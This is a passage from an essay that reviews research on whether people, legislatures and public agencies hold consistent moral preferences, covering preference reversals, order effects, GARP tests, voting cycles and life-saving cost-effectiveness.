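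In the first study, 149 American adults from an online marketplace each used one method. Leaving out ties, people who chose favoured the more effective programme in 57% of pairs, and people who rated favoured it in 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who matched, which required them to supply a number, favoured it in 85%.

The second study tested whether individuals reversed their preferences. Each of 138 students used matching in one session and either choosing or rating in another, at least 13 days apart. On average they favoured the more effective programme in 59% of pairs when they matched and in 44% when they chose or rated, so this time the average preference flipped. Depending on the pair, 24% to 33% of students reversed in the direction Lemli and Landy had predicted, favouring survival when they matched and relief when they chose or rated. Another 13% to 22%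 reversed in the opposite direction, bringing the total to between 40% and 51% of students on any given pair.

The method can't explain all the reversals, because some students probably changed their minds at random over the two weeks. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the number of reversals opposite to the prediction gives a rough estimate of them. The predicted reversals exceeded the opposite ones by 4 to 19 percentage points. That difference is modest for any one pair, but it went the same way in all nine, which would rarely happen by chance.

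In the third study, 126 adults rated the programmes, some seeing two side by side and others seeing one at a time. Those who saw them side by side rated the more effective programme about a point higher on a nine-point scale, while those who saw them one at a time rated the two about equally. The psychologist Christopher Hsee had explained similar results with consumer products by noting that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. People can easily tell that mouth sores are bad, for example, but they need to see another survival rate to know how good 50% is.

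Lemli and Landy argue that when the methods give conflicting ethical judgements, the person is being inconsistent. If the official thinks A would need to save 60% of patients to justify the sores, she can't consistently think that A is the more ethical programme when it saves 50%. Prices and choices are different, because someone can think that one product is worth more money than another and still prefer to own the other. I find this argument convincing, provided that people understand the matching task.

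Many participants may not have understood the task. Lemli and Landy began the online studies with a warm-up question in which one programme was better in both respects, and they excluded anyone who preferred the other. This removed 102 of 251 people from the first study and 123 of 249 from the third, although the third study's results were much the same with everyone included. The treatments were also new to all the participants, and Lemli and Landy expect people to be more consistent in judgements they have made many times. An official who has weighed survival against suffering for twenty years might therefore be more consistent than a student who is new to the choice.

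### Order and wording among professional philosophers

If practice makes moral judgements more stable, professional philosophers' judgements should be more stable than other people's. Some philosophers argued this when early experiments on ordinary people produced embarrassing results. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, calls this the "expertise defense": we can't infer from experiments on untrained people that trained philosophers have unreliable intuitions.

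In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested how consistent people's moral judgements are by varying the order of moral cases. Their best-known cases involve a runaway vehicle that will kill five people. In Switch, you can divert the runaway boxcar onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead (described in Schwitzgebel's 2012 blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*). In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the vehicle's path. Many people accept the first action and reject the second.

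The order in which philosophers and two comparison groups read moral cases affected their judgements by similar amounts. The cases covered the difference between acting and failing to act, moral luck, and the doctrine of the double effect, which permits causing some harms as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers about the general principles behind the cases, the philosophers' answers also depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases, so appealing to those principles wouldn't necessarily have corrected the inconsistency.

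*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that the order of cases affects only judgements about actions people normally accept, and only when the previous case involved an action they rejected. Someone who has just condemned pushing may become less willing to accept Switch, but reading Switch first won't make her more willing to accept pushing. A plausible explanation is that people want each answer to fit the one they have just given. If so, their effort to be consistent within one sitting makes their answers depend on which case came first.

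A defender could say that people learned something from the first case that was relevant to the second. Perhaps reading Push reminds them that the person on the side-track has a claim not to be killed. But this doesn't explain the philosophers' answers about principles, because by then they had all read the same cases.

Wording matters as well as order. In a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first. But if the same programmes are described by how many people will die, so that 400 die for certain under the first, most people prefer the second. Let $u(n)$ be the utility of $n$ survivors. The first preference requires

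$$u(200) > \tfrac13\,u(600) + \tfrac23\,u(0),$$

and the second requires the opposite. Someone with both preferences can't defend them by appealing to caution, since the risks are the same in both descriptions. The kidney official whose answers changed between saving patients and letting them die had the same problem.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers a version of this problem along with trolley cases. Wording and order substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than they affected other academics' answers. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the ...", but this didn't reduce the effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no improvement among philosophers who already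 knew the cases, had a stable opinion about them or claimed expertise in the area.

These results count against the expertise defense, but we can't infer from them how many philosophers are inconsistent. Each person can see the cases for the first time in only one order, so researchers measure order effects by comparing groups. A difference between the groups shows that some people would have answered differently in the other order, though most may still have firm views.

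### The same question on different days

An official might also change her answer when a colleague repeats a question in the same words. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) by asking members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

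Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In one of the harder comparisons, patient A had waited nine years and had no convictions. Patient B had waited seven years and had two convictions, but would gain 15 years of life instead of 10 and had four dependants instead of two.

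A figure of 20% is worse than it sounds. A person's usual answer is whichever one she gave more often, so even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from it only about 34% of the time over six presentations, or 38% over ten. And someone who independently departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions

$$2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

of the time. A ministry that surveyed her once and then checked her answer a week later would often find that it had changed.

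*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, found similar rates. It analysed the answers of 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, but departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on controversial comparisons. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment never changed an answer to a repeated comparison. The paper also cites earlier work on sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict.

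Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the second experiment, people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual ones. For one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. They also had to confirm each decision, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that people who took longer, or who used more features to decide, were somewhat less stable.

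Both teams found that close decisions were the least stable. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up the weights to get a score for each patient, and used a model in which

$$\ln\frac{\text{probability of choosing A}}{\text{probability of choosing B}} = \text{score of A} - \text{score of B}.$$

If the two patients' scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is about 1.4 higher, she chooses A 80% of the time, and if it is about 2.8 higher, 94% of the time. Someone could therefore have a fixed utility function, apply it with a little random error, and still change her mind about hard cases as often as these people did.

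A participant could also have gaps in her ranking of the patients. Participants had to pick one of the two patients, so they couldn't answer that neither had the stronger claim. Someone who thought this would have no reason to pick the same patient next time, and changing her answer wouldn't contradict anything she believed.

But random error and gaps may not explain all of the inconsistency, because people also seemed to change how they decided. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, the figure was about 88%. It fell short of 100% because each model was fitted to only 60 answers, so the 80% should be compared with 88% rather than 100%. Models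 of two different people agreed 73% to 75% of the time, only slightly less often than two models of the same person.

Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak. They sorted people by whether their answers and their models were more stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable in both respects tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable in both respects kept using many features and shifted weight between them.

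These changes could have good or bad causes. A person who stops considering a patient's drinking habits may have decided that they are morally irrelevant, or she may be tired and want to get through the list. Keswani and colleagues think choices alone can't show which, so they recommend asking people for their reasons. They also warn that their study lasted only days, used hypothetical patients and tested laypeople instead of doctors. More than two-thirds of those who started didn't provide three valid sessions, and they may have been less consistent than those who did.

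### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Psychologists have long had a general explanation for such findings, which is that people often don't have a preference ready to report, so they construct one when asked, and the way of asking affects which considerations they use. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and others came to this conclusion after studies that began around 1970. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and also to put a price on each. Typically, one gamble offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second.

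Tversky and his colleagues proposed the prominence hypothesis to explain reversals between choosing and matching. According to this hypothesis, people give more weight to the attribute they consider more important when they choose than when they match, because matching makes them trade one attribute against the other. This fits experiments in which the second attribute is price, but it is harder to apply to cancer treatment, where it isn't obvious whether survival or suffering is more prominent. Lemli and Landy suggest instead that a vivid symptom has more influence when people choose or rate, while matching directs their attention to the numbers.

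The thesis that people construct their preferences can be more or less radical. On a modest version, people have lasting moral values but no fixed rate for trading them off against each other. The official always believes that saving lives and relieving pain are both good, but each time the question comes up, she has to work out how much pain is worth accepting to save a given number of lives. On a radical version, she doesn't have lasting values either.

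The kidney studies support the modest version. If people made up their values from scratch each time, they should also have changed their answers to the easy comparisons, but they almost never did. Their answers were unstable when they had to trade one consideration off against another. That is still a serious problem for a utility function, which consists mostly of rates of trade-off. However, the experiments don't rule out that people have fixed trade-offs and that some questions distort their answers. Whether behaviour could ever reveal those trade-offs is a separate question.

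### Testing many answers at once with GARP

Changes in a person's answers suggest that she lacks a stable utility function. To test whether a set of choices could come from maximising one function, economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied this test to moral judgements about an imaginary war.

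One country is certain to win, but it can end the war sooner by bombing the other country's civilians. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. Let $c$ be the number of civilians spared and $s$ the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. Suppose that in one scenario the available outcomes satisfy

$$s = 6 - 1.5c,$$

so sparing a million civilians costs the lives of 1.5 million soldiers. In another scenario they satisfy

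$$s = 9 - 3c,$$

so sparing a million civilians costs 3 million soldiers.

In the first scenario, a person thinks it right to spare 1 million civilians and save 4.5 million soldiers. In the second, she thinks it right to spare 2.5 million civilians and save 1.5 million soldiers. Each answer looks reasonable by itself. Neither scenario offers the exact outcome she chooses in the other, but each offers a better one.

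| Scenario | What she chose $(c, s)$ | What she could have had $(c, s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 6 - 1.5c$ | (1, 4.5) | (2.5, 2.25) |
| $s = 9 - 3c$ | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 6) |

In the first scenario she passed up (2.5, 2.25), which spares as many civilians as her second choice and saves more soldiers. In the second she passed up (1, 6), which spares as many civilians as her first choice and saves more soldiers. If she were maximising a function $v$ that counts every life as good, we would have

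$$v(1, 4.5) \ge v(2.5, 2.25) > v(2.5, 1.5) \ge v(1, 6) > v(1, 4.5),$$

which is impossible. If she had instead chosen (1.5, 4.5) in the second scenario, there would be no contradiction, because the first scenario offered nothing as good as that.

With more scenarios, GARP also rules out longer circles through several choices. Conversely, the economist Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that if a person chooses from straight-line sets like these and her choices contain no such circle, there is a well-behaved function that she could have been maximising.

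James Andreoni and John Miller had used this test in *Giving according to GARP* (2002), an experiment on whether people have consistent preferences for altruism. But giving can reflect personal preferences as well as moral ones. Guzmán and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they felt was morally right in a war between two foreign countries.

### The war experiment

In 2016, Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults online to judge 21 scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many would be saved per civilian killed. In each scenario, people picked from a list of options that ran from killing no civilians to saving all the soldiers. Six scenarios offered only these two extremes, and the rest also had options in between.

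Everyone went through the scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Across the two versions, 71% of participants chose at least one compromise that killed some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Of those who compromised in a given version, 85% did so three or more times, so these weren't occasional slips. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

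Guzmán and colleagues then counted each participant's GARP violations, out of a possible 152, and compared the participants with several kinds of simulated agents. The table gives the results for the baseline version.

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Agents who answered at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
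| Agents who matched the participants' average response to the numbers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent agents with one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The row for participants who compromised is the most informative, because anyone who always saves all the soldiers or always spares all the civilians passes GARP automatically. People who compromised could easily have contradicted themselves, but most never did.

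The last row shows that a person can pass GARP without being perfectly consistent. When Guzmán and colleagues changed one answer at random, 39% of the otherwise consistent agents still had no violations. But the participants did better than these agents, so large random errors must have been rare.

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated a function for an imaginary person whose answers were the average of everyone's. With one of its parameters rounded to 2, it has the form

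$$v(c, s) = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each additional life of one kind adds less than the one before, which favours compromises. The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the baseline version, 0.49 when they had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

For the scenario in which $s = 6 - 1.5c$, the best choice under the baseline function is to spare about 2.0 million civilians and save 2.9 million soldiers. If the soldiers are volunteers, the best choice is to spare 2.9 million civilians and save only 1.6 million soldiers. None of the other experiments comes closer to producing an explicit moral utility function. However, this function describes the participants' average preferences, which may not be those of any one participant. For example, if half the participants always spared the civilians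 and the other half always saved the soldiers, the average would be a compromise that all of them rejected.

### Greene's objection and the reply

Guzmán and colleagues designed the experiment partly to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model. In this model, the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm against it, while slower reasoning adds up the lives saved. In earlier work with Cushman, Greene had suggested that we can't weigh this alarm against other values. If so, people should either refuse to bomb any civilians or follow their reasoning and save as many lives as possible. They shouldn't feel that killing a million civilians is right but killing two million is too many.

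Greene responded in a letter that his theory doesn't rule out compromise judgements, citing work in which emotion and calculation combine into an overall verdict. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) replied that he had missed their main point, which was to explain why people's compromises were consistent with one another, not why people compromised at all. They argued that the dual-process model has no mechanism that searches for the best available option, so even a version that allowed compromises would produce many GARP violations.

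This is a fair criticism of the model as it stands, since a theory that says only that emotion and calculation combine doesn't predict which compromise a person will choose. But Guzmán and colleagues go further and claim that neither an inflexible rule nor conscious reasoning could produce compromises that satisfy GARP. They say a person who reasoned through the task would have to remember up to 435 relations between options and check every new answer against them.

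That claim is too strong, because a person can also pass GARP by following a simple rule. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. In the two scenarios above, she would choose (2, 3) and (1.5, 4.5). Apart from rounding, this rule never violates GARP, because the halfway point is always the option with the largest value of $c \times s$. She can follow it without knowing that she is maximising a function or remembering her previous answers. The rule can't explain the average results, since people saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some individuals may have used it, or another simple rule, so passing GARP doesn't show that a judgement was intuitive.

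If a person's answers satisfy GARP, a utility function can represent them, whether they came from an unconscious calculation, a blend of emotion and reasoning, or a rule of thumb. So whether people have a moral utility function doesn't depend on who is right about the psychology.

### Whether the findings conflict

Lemli and Landy found that up to half of their students contradicted themselves about a pair of treatments, while Guzmán and colleagues found that most people went through 21 war scenarios without a single contradiction. These results are compatible because GARP compares answers to one kind of question. Guzmán and colleagues' participants always picked from a list and completed the whole survey in about 15 minutes. If Lemli and Landy's students had matched 21 pairs in a row, their answers might have been just as consistent with one another and still have conflicted with the choices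 they made two weeks before.

Guzmán and colleagues have a theory that would explain this. They think the mind builds what they call a rightness function for the situation at hand, uses it to find the best available option, and then discards it. The function lasts while someone works through similar scenarios, so their answers are consistent. When the situation changes, the mind builds another. In the experiment, 78% of participants gave different answers in the two versions of the war, and about half of those people had no GARP violations in either version, so they seem to have used a different consistent function in each.

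This is a specific form of the thesis that people construct their preferences. If the mind sets the weights afresh each time, a question that draws attention to survival rates could make it give survival more weight, and one that draws attention to mouth sores could make it give survival less. People would then answer consistently when asked in the same way, but reverse their preferences when asked in the other way. The theory can also accommodate the kidney studies, since a person who returns two days later has to build a new function, whose weights may differ a little from the old ones.

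But the war experiment doesn't contain any preference reversals. Its two versions differ in whether people consented to the war. Most participants treated consent as morally important, and 69% never chose an option that was harsher on unwilling people than on willing ones in the same scenario. Someone who gives less weight to soldiers because they volunteered is responding to a new fact, and a single, more detailed function could represent both sets of her answers. So the experiment shows that people can switch functions for a good reason. The theory also allows switching for a bad reason, but the evidence that people do this comes from the other studies.

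A more direct test would keep the facts of the war the same and change only the question. Some scenarios could describe the civilians spared, and others the civilians killed. In a matching task, participants could also state how many soldiers an attack would have to save to justify killing a million civilians. If they passed GARP under each method but with different weights, that would strongly support the theory. If the weights stayed the same, the reversals in Lemli and Landy's studies might be due more to unfamiliar treatments and confusing instructions.

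The tasks also differ in difficulty. The war scenarios involve two quantities, both measured in lives, while the kidney comparisons involve up to eight features with no common unit. Keswani and colleagues found that people who used more features gave less stable answers, so we should expect people to judge the war scenarios more consistently even if nobody ever discards a function.

We could again give each person a single utility function by treating the method of asking as part of the outcome, but the official would hardly accept that function as an account of what she thinks is right. To get a function she could defend to a patient, she has to decide which of her answers to keep.

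## Votes and spending decisions of real public bodies

Researchers can't put the same moral question to a parliament twice, as they can with one person, so they have to work from the votes it has taken and the money it has spent. The theorems don't establish how often majority cycles occur, and estimates depend heavily on how researchers determine what the members wanted.

### Segregation and slavery in the US Congress

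The political scientist William Riker thought cycles had shaped some of the most important decisions in American history. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that different voting systems can produce different results from the same preferences, so we can't treat the result of a vote as the will of the people. Two of his best-known examples concern race.

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to give the states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment that would offer the money only to states whose schools were integrated. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker explained this by dividing the House into three blocs, whose rankings the blog post Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) sets out:

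| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | no bill | amended bill | original bill |
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | original bill | no bill | amended bill |

If each bloc was united, any two could outvote the third. One majority then preferred the amended bill to the original, another preferred the original to no bill, and a third majority preferred no bill to the amended one. The three kidney blocs disagreed in the same way.

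But the House voted on only two of these three pairs. It never chose between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer what a majority would have done. Other rankings would have produced the same two votes:

| What the blocs wanted | Option that beats both others |
|---|---|
| Riker's rankings | none, because there is a cycle |
| As Riker has it, but Southern Democrats preferred no bill to the original | no bill |
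| As Riker has it, but Republicans preferred the original to the amended bill and backed the amendment to sink it | original bill |

The second row is plausible if many Southern Democrats disliked federal aid as such. The third requires the Republicans to have voted strategically, supporting an amendment they disliked to make the whole bill unacceptable to the South. These possibilities also differ morally, because in one a majority wanted to pay for segregated schools and in another a majority wanted to pay for no schools.

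The same problem arises whenever a legislature with three options votes on an amendment and then on the bill. It holds only two votes, but a cycle consists of three majorities, so the historian has to infer at least one of them.

Riker's other example is from 1846, when President Polk asked Congress for money to help negotiate peace with Mexico. David Wilmot, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery from any territory the United States acquired. The House passed the bill with the ban, but the Senate's session ended before it voted. Riker sorted the members of the House into groups, mainly by party, region and attitude to the war, and gave each group a ranking of three outcomes: the money without the ban, the money with the ban, and no money. When he counted the groups, the majorities formed a cycle. He thought politicians who kept losing on other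 issues had created the cycle deliberately, by raising slavery to split the coalition that kept beating them.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie disputed Riker's cycles case by case in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He checked the congressional record of the Wilmot votes and concluded that Riker had misread one of them and that the votes, read correctly, showed no cycle. He blamed the bill's failure in 1846 on mischief and blunders rather than on unstable majorities. Senator John Davis of Massachusetts was still speaking on the bill when time ran out. Congress approved the money without the ban the following year.

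Mackie also rejected Riker's claim that there was a cycle in the delegates' preferences over how to choose a president at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He argued that Riker had treated similar proposals as identical, and that there was no cycle once they were distinguished. As in the example of the dinner guest and the last apple, whether the choices are inconsistent depends on which options count as the same.

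More generally, Riker's arguments rely on logically possible examples, but Mackie points out in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that real people's rankings tend to resemble one another, and that reasonable voting rules then usually pick the same outcome. *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a review of his book, found him less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory. That seems fair, since no amount of history could refute Arrow's theorem. But the theorem doesn't establish how often members have the rankings that cause trouble, and Riker needed his historical cases to show that they often do.

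Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker still discuss the Wilmot case as an apparent paradox of voting, together with the House's votes on the Revenue Act of 1932. They also describe a more common gap between a legislature and its members. In 1993 the House passed both a budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of its members voted for both. The two decisions are compatible, but someone who inferred the House's values from everything it enacted that year would arrive at a combination that few of its members supported.

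### How often majorities form cycles

If voters ranked candidates at random, majority preferences would form a cycle in about 9% of large elections with three candidates. With ten candidates and 25 voters, nearly half of elections would have no candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head. These figures are best treated as a warning about what could happen if opinions had no structure.

Surveys of the evidence have found cycles to be less common, but the surveys were inconclusive for a long time. In 2014, Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%, but researchers are more likely to write about an election if they find a cycle in it. He concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. An earlier survey, *Condorcet’s Paradox* (2006), concluded that cycles weren't widespread, though some cases were clear. For example, *An Empirical Example of the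 Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found a cyclical majority in a poll about who should be Denmark's prime minister.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021. They used post-election surveys in which about 424,000 people in total rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They counted a higher rating for one party than another as a preference, then worked out who would have won every possible contest between two parties.

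In all 212 parliamentary elections, one party beat every other head-to-head. Among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle that left no such winner. Cycles among the lower-placed parties and candidates were also rare. In the whole dataset, only five of about 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

A survey can miss a cycle that exists in the population or show one that doesn't. Regenwetter et al. had studied this risk using realistic distributions of rankings, and Barbaro and Kurella tested for it by drawing 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample contained a cycle. Even for Peru's presidential election, 74% of the samples gave a transitive ranking, and giving more weight to under-represented groups of voters removed the cycle.

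Their explanation is a looser version of Black's result about single-peaked preferences. Most voters judge parties partly by how far they are from the voter's own position on a left-right scale, so they seldom rank the party in the middle last. In the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centrist D66 below both of its closest rivals, the conservative VVD and the green GroenLinks.

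This structure prevents cycles even when contests are close. In the Dutch survey, D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If D66 still beat GroenLinks, a cycle would arise only if both of these narrow majorities reversed. Only about 5% of respondents favoured both reversals, ranking GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. A random change in the sample would be very unlikely to add enough of them.

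Actual ballots show a similar pattern to survey ratings. To test a new way of counting votes, Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected elections in which voters ranked the candidates. They checked how often one candidate would have beaten each of the others in a two-way contest.

| Elections | Number | With a candidate who beats every other |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 99.6% |
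| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls had far fewer voters. Those that produced a winner had an average of 33 ballots for nine options. With so few voters, two options can easily tie, so the absence of a winner doesn't always mean a cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, looked directly for cycles in an earlier set of polls. He found them in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, but in 2% of those with at least a hundred. A parliament with several hundred members is closer to the second group, while a ministry's committee may be closer to the first.

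Both American exceptions were cycles. One occurred in a 2021 election for a Minneapolis city council seat, with roughly 10,000 voters. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead, Arab would have beaten everyone. A cycle this fragile is better evidence that the voters were evenly divided than that their values were incoherent.

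These results make it unlikely that large electorates often have cyclic preferences about parties and candidates. They are weaker evidence about parliaments, because parties compete along a few familiar lines, whereas a legislator can write an amendment to divide the other side, as Riker believed Wilmot's allies had done. Researchers have reported a few probable cycles in legislatures, including some in the Dutch parliament in the 1990s, but most such claims, like Riker's, depend on reconstructed rankings.

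### The House of Commons rejects every option

On 4 February 2003 the House of Commons voted on the future of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. Members rejected abolition by 390 votes to 172, according to *House of Commons* (2003), an entry in TheyWorkForYou's online record of parliamentary votes. Other TheyWorkForYou entries for that day show that they also rejected a fully appointed chamber, by 323 to 245, and a chamber with 80% of its members elected, by 284 to 281. A wholly elected chamber lost by 289 to 272, as a minister told the Commons a year later in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 February 2004 vol 417 cc1264-5* (2004). The other mixtures of elected and appointed members failed too. The Independent's *PM 'committed' to Lords reform after votes fiasco* described the result as chaotic, and McLean, Spirling and Russell (2003) used it as a case study in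 *None of the Above*.

The Commons may have had a coherent view. If all members voted for a proposal exactly when they preferred it to the existing Lords, then the existing Lords beat every proposal in a two-way contest, which makes it the clear winner by majority rule. The losing proposals might still have formed a cycle, but there is no sign of one in the votes.

The members may not have voted that way, however. Someone who wanted a wholly elected chamber could vote against the 80% option because she hoped to get the whole reform, or because she thought a partial reform would last for decades. Suppose 100 members have these rankings and each votes only for their favourite:

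| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | appointed | 80% elected | wholly elected |
| 25 | 80% elected | wholly elected | appointed |
| 35 | wholly elected | 80% elected | appointed |

All three proposals lose, the best of them by 60 to 40. Yet a majority of 60 members prefer the 80% option to an appointed chamber, and 65 prefer it to a wholly elected one. The members' preferences are single-peaked, so they have a consistent collective ranking, but their votes do not show it.

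Something similar could have happened in the real votes. An appointed chamber received 245 votes and an 80% elected one received 281, a total of 526, and about 565 members took part in each vote. So most members could have voted for one of these two proposals without either passing. The 80% option also failed narrowly. If two of its opponents had supported it, it would have passed by 283 to 282, and the Commons would not have rejected every option.

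To learn the members' collective ranking, the Commons would have had to compare the proposals with each other. The seven proposals for the chamber's membership, apart from abolition, form 21 pairs. Members voted on none of these pairs, since each vote was for or against a single proposal.

The Commons voted again in 2007, after a general election had changed its membership. It supported an 80% elected chamber by 305 to 267 and rejected a half-elected one by 418 to 155 (Los Angeles Times, 2007). It also supported a wholly elected chamber on the same day, so it approved two incompatible proposals. A member could consistently support both if she thought either would be an improvement. But we can't tell from these votes which of the two the Commons preferred, just as we can't from the 2003 votes.

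### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can set members' preferences instead of guessing them. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott (1978) asked committees of five people to choose a point on a plane by majority vote. They paid each member according to where the final point lay, with the highest payment at a different point for each member. Members could propose changes to the current point until a majority agreed to stop.

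In some of the experiments, Fiorina and Plott arranged the payments so that one point would beat every other, and the committees usually ended up close to it. In other experiments there was no such point, so any result could lose to some other proposal. The results still tended to fall in the same part of the plane, although McKelvey's theorem suggests that such a committee could end up almost anywhere. Fiorina and Plott suspected that some undiscovered theory would explain this clustering.

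William Bianco and colleagues (2006) later reanalysed experiments of this kind and found that most results fell within the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set if it can beat every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats it. Options far from what most members want generally don't qualify. This helps to explain why committees don't choose just any option, but it doesn't give them a ranking. For example, all three kidney policies are in the uncovered set, because each beats one of the others directly and the remaining one in two steps.

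The members of these committees were dividing up money and had little reason to refuse a compromise. A member who thinks a policy violates someone's rights may be less willing to compromise. The experiments show that majority rule can work fairly predictably even when every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, but they are a poor guide to how a divided parliament would handle slavery.

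### What public bodies pay to save a year of life

A public body's votes show, at best, how it ranks a few options, but its spending might show how much it values them. Suppose a ministry cares only about saving as many years of life as possible, and can spend a little more or less on each programme. It shouldn't pay \$100,000 to save a year of life in one programme while it could save another year for \$10,000 elsewhere, because moving the \$100,000 there would save ten years instead of one.

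Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. They adjusted the estimates to make them comparable, and calculated the net cost of each measure for every year of life it saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over \$10 billion for each year of life. The medians differed greatly between types of measure:

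| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | \$19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | \$48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | \$2,800,000 |

At these prices, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxins would save about 147 years through medical care. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tengs and John Graham (1996) examined 185 measures that together cost the country about \$21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures could have prevented about 60,000 more.

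A defender of the existing pattern can reply that other things matter besides years of life. People who breathe polluted air haven't consented to the risk, whereas many drivers and patients have accepted theirs. Slovic found that people judge a hazard to be more serious if they dread it or can't control it. A government could share these concerns and still have a utility function, one that gives more weight to a year of life lost to pollution than to a year lost to heart disease.

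The reply is right in principle, but the weight would have to be very large. In the war experiment by Guzmán and colleagues, when equal numbers of civilians were spared and soldiers saved, one more civilian was worth about 1.25 conscripts or 2 volunteers under the average function. So the soldiers' consent changed the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.6. People may care more about consent when they think about pollution than when they think about war, but 1.6 is far below 147.

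Some of the gap comes from how analysts count. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5% a year. A toxin may cause cancer only after several decades, and at this rate a year of life saved 30 years from now counts as

$$\frac{1}{1.05^{30}} \approx 0.23$$

of a year saved today. Without discounting, a measure against such a cancer would look about four times cheaper. Controlling toxins can also prevent illnesses that don't kill anyone and protect wildlife, and a cost per year of life leaves out both benefits.

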